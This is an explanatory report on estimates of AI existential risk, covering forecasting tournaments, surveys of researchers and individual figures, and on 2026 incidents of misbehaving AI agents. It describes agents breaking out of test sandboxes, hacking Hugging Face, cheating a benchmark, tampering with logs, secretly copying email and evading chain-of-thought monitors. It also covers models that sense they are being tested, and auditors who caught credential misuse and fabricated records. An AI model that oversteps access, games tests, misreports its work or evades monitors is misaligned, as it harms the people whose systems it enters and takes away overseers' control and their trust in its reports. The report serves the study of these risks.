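The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, was mainly about the chance of catastrophe by 2100. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon enough to award a prize for it, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts and for giving persuasive reasons.

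The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Extinction included a fall in the population to below 5,000. The superforecasters' median was 2.13 per cent, and the experts' 12 per cent, for a disaster in which AI caused the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Months of discussion narrowed the gap between the groups' estimates only slightly.

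In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even so, the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

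The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, such as by causing a major fall in population or in people's well-being. The sceptics put the chance at 30 per cent and the worried group at 40 per cent. Their disagreement was therefore more about how soon and how completely things could go wrong than about whether AI could do great harm.

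These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the tournament ended before ChatGPT came out and the follow-up took place more than three years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the debates still show that informed people can examine the same evidence together for weeks and end up with estimates that differ by a factor of more than 100.

### Asking AI researchers

AI Impacts asks researchers about extinction in several ways, and gives each version to a different random group. In its 2023 survey, each version asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The answers were:

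| Cause and period in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so the median in the last row shouldn't be higher than the median in the first. It was twice as high, probably because naming a cause made the disaster easier to picture.

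The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. Reporters sometimes mix the two up, as IFLScience did when it called the 5 per cent median a mean.

AI Impacts published the newest large survey in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the question in the first row had risen to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions, 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

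The median doubled in about a year, but the mean rose by about two points. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump when few of them change their minds. Suppose that 510 of 1,000 researchers answer 5 per cent or less, and the rest answer 10 or more. If 20 people move from 5 to 10 per cent, the median jumps from 5 to 10, while the mean rises by a tenth of a point. The new survey is good evidence that researchers' worry hadn't fallen by the end of 2024, but poor evidence that it had doubled.

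In the smaller, more recent Cybernews poll of October 2026, respondents instead rated how plausible it was that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech reports that 30.4 per cent thought it very plausible and another 33.3 per cent somewhat plausible. We can't turn these answers into a probability of extinction, because a person might call a 2 per cent chance "plausible", and a major risk to humanity might not be a risk of extinction.

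### Who answers, and how they are asked

About nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its latest survey didn't respond. This matters only if they hold different views from those who did, and at least one earlier refusal suggests that some do. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of the questions took the point of view of people who fear extinction. If others refused for the same reason, the survey lost some of the people most likely to give low estimates.

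There may also be a bias in the other direction, because *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. We don't know which effect is larger. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader says that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its methods are.

Estimates can also depend heavily on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard event whose audience answered a version of the 2023 question beforehand. Their mean estimate was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent for the researchers. People who attend an event about existential risk are likely to be worried about it already, though the organisers also reworded the question and offered ranges instead of asking for a number.

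*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the responses of 241 models from 33 developers to the 2023 question. The models were trained on human writing and may be repeating a popular figure, so their agreement with researchers isn't independent evidence.

The format in which people are asked to answer can affect their estimates more than who they are. The organisers of the 2022 tournament also questioned members of the American public. The median chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 2 per cent when they asked for a percentage, but about one in 30 million when they asked for odds of "one in" some number and gave examples of other rare events. Most people have little practice with very small probabilities, so 1 or 2 per cent may be the smallest answer that comes to mind.

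Survey results also differ when the questions are open-ended. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with AI Impacts' results, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

### What counts as catastrophe, and by when

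*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a disaster could kill billions of people and destroy civilisation without ending the species. Anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction therefore has to explain what would kill the survivors. AI Impacts' question is broader because it also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose their power.

Paul Christiano's estimates from April 2023 show how much one person's answer can depend on the outcome being estimated. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, and the chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI at 20 per cent. He put the chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future in some way within the same ten years at 46 per cent. Journalists who wanted a single figure for "doom" usually chose 46 per cent.

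The period matters just as much, because a 10 per cent risk of extinction with no period given could mean 10 per cent per decade, per century or over some other period. If the risk were 10 per cent in every decade, the chance of surviving a century would be 0.9^10, or 35 per cent, so the risk over the century would be 65 per cent. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over a century is only about 1 per cent per decade. The real risk probably won't be constant, since it may be concentrated in the years when AI first surpasses people.

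### Individual estimates

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, several researchers gave their own estimates. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) includes estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (The Jerusalem Post) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called his own estimate "ridiculously high". The table lists these estimates alongside some older ones.

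| Person | Date | Outcome and period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | April 2024 | Existential catastrophe, no period | Below 0.01% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | June 2024 | Existential catastrophe, no period | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly", no period | 25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | Extinction within a decade | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
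| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction within a decade | Above 10% |
| Marcus Williams | September 2026 | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Neel Nanda | Autumn 2026 | Extinction, no period | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Autumn 2026 | Extinction, no period | About 50% |

The non-profit Palisade Research interviewed Irving and Nanda as part of a series. It admits that it found people through its own contacts and that most of those who agreed had something to say, so the interviewees aren't a representative sample of any group. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* adds that members of safety teams are overrepresented. People may join such teams because they are worried, and they may also know more about the danger than their colleagues do. We can't separate these two effects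 using their estimates alone.

Some of the figures also depend on one another. Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression was of a risk above 50 per cent, but that he gave 10 to 20 per cent because people he respected thought the risk was lower. It is reasonable to take other people's views into account in this way, but if many experts do it, the published estimates will be closer together than the experts' own judgements, and averaging them will count some opinions several times.

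Hubinger's estimate is about future systems. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he described the estimate as a personal view and rated the risk from current models as low. So a test showing that today's models are safe wouldn't contradict him. A forecast like his depends heavily on how fast AI improves.

### How far apart people remain

Individual estimates range from zero, by the investor Marc Andreessen, to at least 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Estimates vary widely even without these extremes. The two groups that debated each other in 2023 had estimates of 0.12 and 20 per cent. In the latest large survey, about a quarter of the researchers gave at least 25 per cent, and nearly half gave less than 10 per cent. Some of this variation arises because people were asked different questions, but the two debating groups were answering the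 same one.

These estimates differ so much that many must be badly wrong, and we can't tell which because there are no past cases to check them against.

Several estimates are at or near 10 per cent, but they don't all refer to the same outcome or period. Ten per cent was the researchers' median in December 2024 and the language models' answer in 2026, and Hubinger, Nanda and Hinton gave similar figures that autumn. The researchers meant extinction or disempowerment at any time, while Hubinger meant the death of every human within ten years, which is a far more alarming claim. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton called 10 per cent not unreasonable in a BBC interview, but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Many people probably use 10 per cent to mean that the danger is unlikely but too likely to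 ignore, rather than as a measurement.

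## What present systems show about the danger

Systems that some people already call AGI sometimes ignore explicit restrictions, and even break into other people's computers, to finish a task. It is much less clear whether they could threaten humanity, and the tests that might help answer that question are getting harder to trust.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well agents find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they communicated anyway, got onto the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The model mainly responsible was an internal one, comparable in scale to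 GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards.

Hugging Face's investigators believe an agent worked out that the site might hold the benchmark's solutions and went looking for them. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over five days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's premises. About 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board. Greenblatt writes in a summary of the findings that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole benchmark within four hours. They then spent days working together to get the scoring program to accept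 their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

This looks like a small case of what Bostrom predicted. The agents were pursuing an ordinary goal, a good score, and it led them to acquire access that nobody had given them and to hide what they were doing. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they sought power for anything beyond the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is only mildly comforting, because Bostrom's pi machine would also be dangerous without malice.

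The incident only partly supports the hope that dangerous behaviour will show up early, while it is still easy to correct. The behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research systems in May, more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. But the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. Carlsmith was probably right to expect warnings before a trillion-dollar disaster, but people may not respond to them in time.

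### Incidents at other companies, and since

Other developers had similar incidents. At the end of July, Anthropic revealed that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) adds Meta to the companies whose agents escaped from test environments that summer, and *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) adds Google. Because these were different models from different developers, the behaviour is hard to blame on one company's carelessness.

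The UK AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour in its own tests. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents from both companies took actions they had no permission for, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code. Cross reports that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 per cent. Agents may do this less often in ordinary work than in tests, but companies run them so often that even a far lower rate would produce many incidents.

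More incidents have been reported since October. OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that one of its agents had written scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agent never ran them, and that OpenAI suspects the cause was training meant to make models resist manipulation. Meta employees complained that the company's assistant, Muse, had read private messages, though Meta called these isolated incidents. The security company NewCore counted 31 attempts in five days by two of xAI's agents to get into apps on its staff's accounts. One agent's owner had told it four times not to act on its own. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* notes that none of the attempts succeeded. NewCore sells protection against AI agents, so it had a reason to publicise the attempts.

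The number of incidents is hard to establish. California, which sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had made only 27 public. No court has tested this allegation. Cross reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are examining tens of thousands of episodes. These figures count different things, and a single episode might be anything from a script that never ran to a break-in that lasted for days.

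### How much harm they did

The damage so far is small compared with the catastrophes people fear. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the benchmarks, and that its other customer-facing models and datasets were unaffected. The agents also exposed some private data and credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging. OpenAI's own customers lost nothing, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that no bank had suffered from such an incident by late November.

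People have also blamed AI for harm it probably didn't do. In November, computer failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic. The US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence was responsible, though he himself was 98 per cent certain the failures weren't cyberattacks. Investigators traced them to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

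But the damage was limited partly because the agents were looking for test answers that seemed to be on a website for software developers. If the answers had been in a hospital's records, the same behaviour could have been much more harmful. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused them to misbehave. Until somebody answers those questions, the size of the damage is weak evidence about what more capable agents would do.

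Stuart Russell calls the July attack a "significant loss of control". A United Nations panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, and for some days in July OpenAI arguably couldn't. OpenAI then regained control, so the incident was nowhere near existential. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by a large group of experts, judged that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed to escape human control for good. It came out in February, so its judgement doesn't take the summer's incidents into account.

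OpenAI has also become quicker to intervene. On 20 September an agent in training gained limited internet access. California's complaint says that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the training run continued for another two hours. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for up to 11 days. It has since built a system that can halt an agent's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The system removes one cause of delay, but a person or program still has to recognise the problem and give the order.

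### Better behaviour, weaker evidence

Newer models seem to behave better. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests, though it more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on its work. We wouldn't expect these results if more capable systems were necessarily less obedient.

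How much they reassure us depends on how well the tests can detect a badly aligned model. Suppose that we start with a credence of 20 per cent that a model is badly aligned, and that a well-aligned model always passes. If a badly aligned one passes 10 per cent of the time, then after a pass our credence in bad alignment should be

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 per cent. If a badly aligned model passes 90 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 18 per cent, and the test has told us almost nothing. A model that can tell when somebody is testing it may be closer to the second case.

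GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI is losing ground if scores stay level while the tests become more misleading. He also suspects that the model sensed it was being tested and so did worse on some tasks about biological threats, whether or not it consciously chose to. This could explain why OpenAI's own tests found little change since GPT-6 Astra while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, but the two sets of tests may have measured different things.

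Recognising a test can make a model look less safe than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how testers will judge them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Part of the gap seems to come from what a model thinks a test is for. For instance, a model that thinks the test measures hacking skill might conclude that it is supposed to ignore the warning. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still somewhat useful for comparing them.

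Developers can also look for evidence in a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Another program can check this for signs of a plan to cheat, but only if the model writes its plans down. OpenAI found that Astra could evade such monitors, mostly in tests where it was told to try, and saw no evidence that it was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra could solve mathematical problems without writing down any reasoning, including some that would take a human expert about half an hour. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend.

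GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading these monitors in some tests. Mowshowitz expects them to soon be of little use where they matter most, though he grants that a monitor that sees a model's actions as well as its reasoning can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The agents at Hugging Face left thousands of recorded actions, so investigators had plenty of evidence even without the agents' reasoning.

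OpenAI also uses AI auditors, which keep changing a model's task and surroundings to provoke bad behaviour. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that got in the way, and making up records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Nobody knows how many faults the auditors missed. OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls a full argument for the safety of a training run an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

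Outsiders could check some of this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November. Apollo Research, for example, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts this with Sam Altman's promise in September of "employee-like access". OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

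### "AGI is here and we are still alive"

If AGI has already arrived, the fact that everyone is still alive is some evidence that the fear of it was wrong, but it is far from enough to prove it.

Suppose we are undecided between two hypotheses. On one, danger begins at human level, and every year with AGI carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. On the other, danger begins only far above human level, and a year with AGI carries no such chance. We give each a credence of 50 per cent. A year then passes safely. Our credence in the first hypothesis should now be

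(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44.

One safe year lowers the probability from 50 to about 44 per cent, because a safe year was likely on either hypothesis. Three safe years would lower it to 34 per cent, and ten to about 10 per cent. Someone who thinks that AGI arrived with Astra in September 2026 has seen only three safe months, which lower it to 49 per cent. Someone who dates AGI to 2023 has seen more safe years, but with much weaker systems.

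Our survival supports the hypothesis that AI becomes dangerous only far above human level, which is where several companies are trying to go. A safe year gives us no reason to favour the hypothesis that AI isn't dangerous at any level over this one, so it doesn't show that the fear was wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares made their prediction about superintelligence, so harmless weaker systems don't refute it. Our survival is, however, strong evidence against the view that the first AGI was sure to kill everyone within weeks.

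We have observed misbehaviour as well as survival. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a year with an incident like the one at Hugging Face is twice as likely if danger begins at human level as it is otherwise. After the safe year, the odds on that hypothesis were 0.8 to 1. The incident doubles them to 1.6 to 1, a credence of about 62 per cent, which is higher than where we started. The right multiplier depends on why the agents misbehaved. If poor security explains most of it, the incident should change our credence much less.

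A further difficulty is that anyone who checks will find that humanity has survived, because if AI had killed everyone, nobody would be left to check. The same problem affected the cosmic-ray argument for the safety of particle colliders. Some people infer that survival is no evidence at all and would leave the credence at 50 per cent.

An example from the philosopher John Leslie supports the opposite conclusion. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and all of them miss. Although he couldn't have observed his own death, his survival still gives him good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, we can imagine 100 worlds, half with each kind of danger. After a year, people survive in 40 worlds of the first kind and all 50 of the second. A survivor who doesn't know which kind she lives in should put the probability of the first at 40 out of 90, the same 44 per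 cent as before.

Philosophers haven't settled which way of reasoning is right, but in this example the answers differ by only six percentage points. The problem also arises only for extinction. If people permanently lost control of AI but stayed alive, they could observe the loss, so not having observed one is ordinary evidence.

### Abilities and access

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about two months before Astra's launch prompted the September claims that AGI had arrived. The attack depended on the agents' skill at breaking into computers and on the conditions in which OpenAI ran them. It would have been just as serious if everyone had already agreed to use the term AGI.

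Developers' safety rules mostly tie precautions to particular abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes commitments to stop developing a model if particular worrying abilities appear before protections are ready. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on the same day. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical for computer security and High for biology and chemistry, but that Astra was the only one of the two rated High for AI self-improvement. A single verdict on whether each model is an AGI would not show that difference.

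These ratings measure what a model could do without safeguards, not how likely it is to do harm, so they can rise while the risk from a particular use of the model stays low. For example, METR called the risk from Anthropic's July models low while thinking that the models might have crossed a warning threshold.

How a company deploys a model matters as much as the model's abilities. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the evaluation ran with reduced safeguards. American banks have drawn a similar lesson. Reuters reports that several now limit how long their agents can work, keep passwords out of the agents' reach and separate them from critical systems.

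Such limits are hardest to apply to agents that do AI research, since their work often requires access to the systems a developer most wants to protect. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes how a model could alter test results or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. Either might look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm, but could weaken the safeguards on later models.
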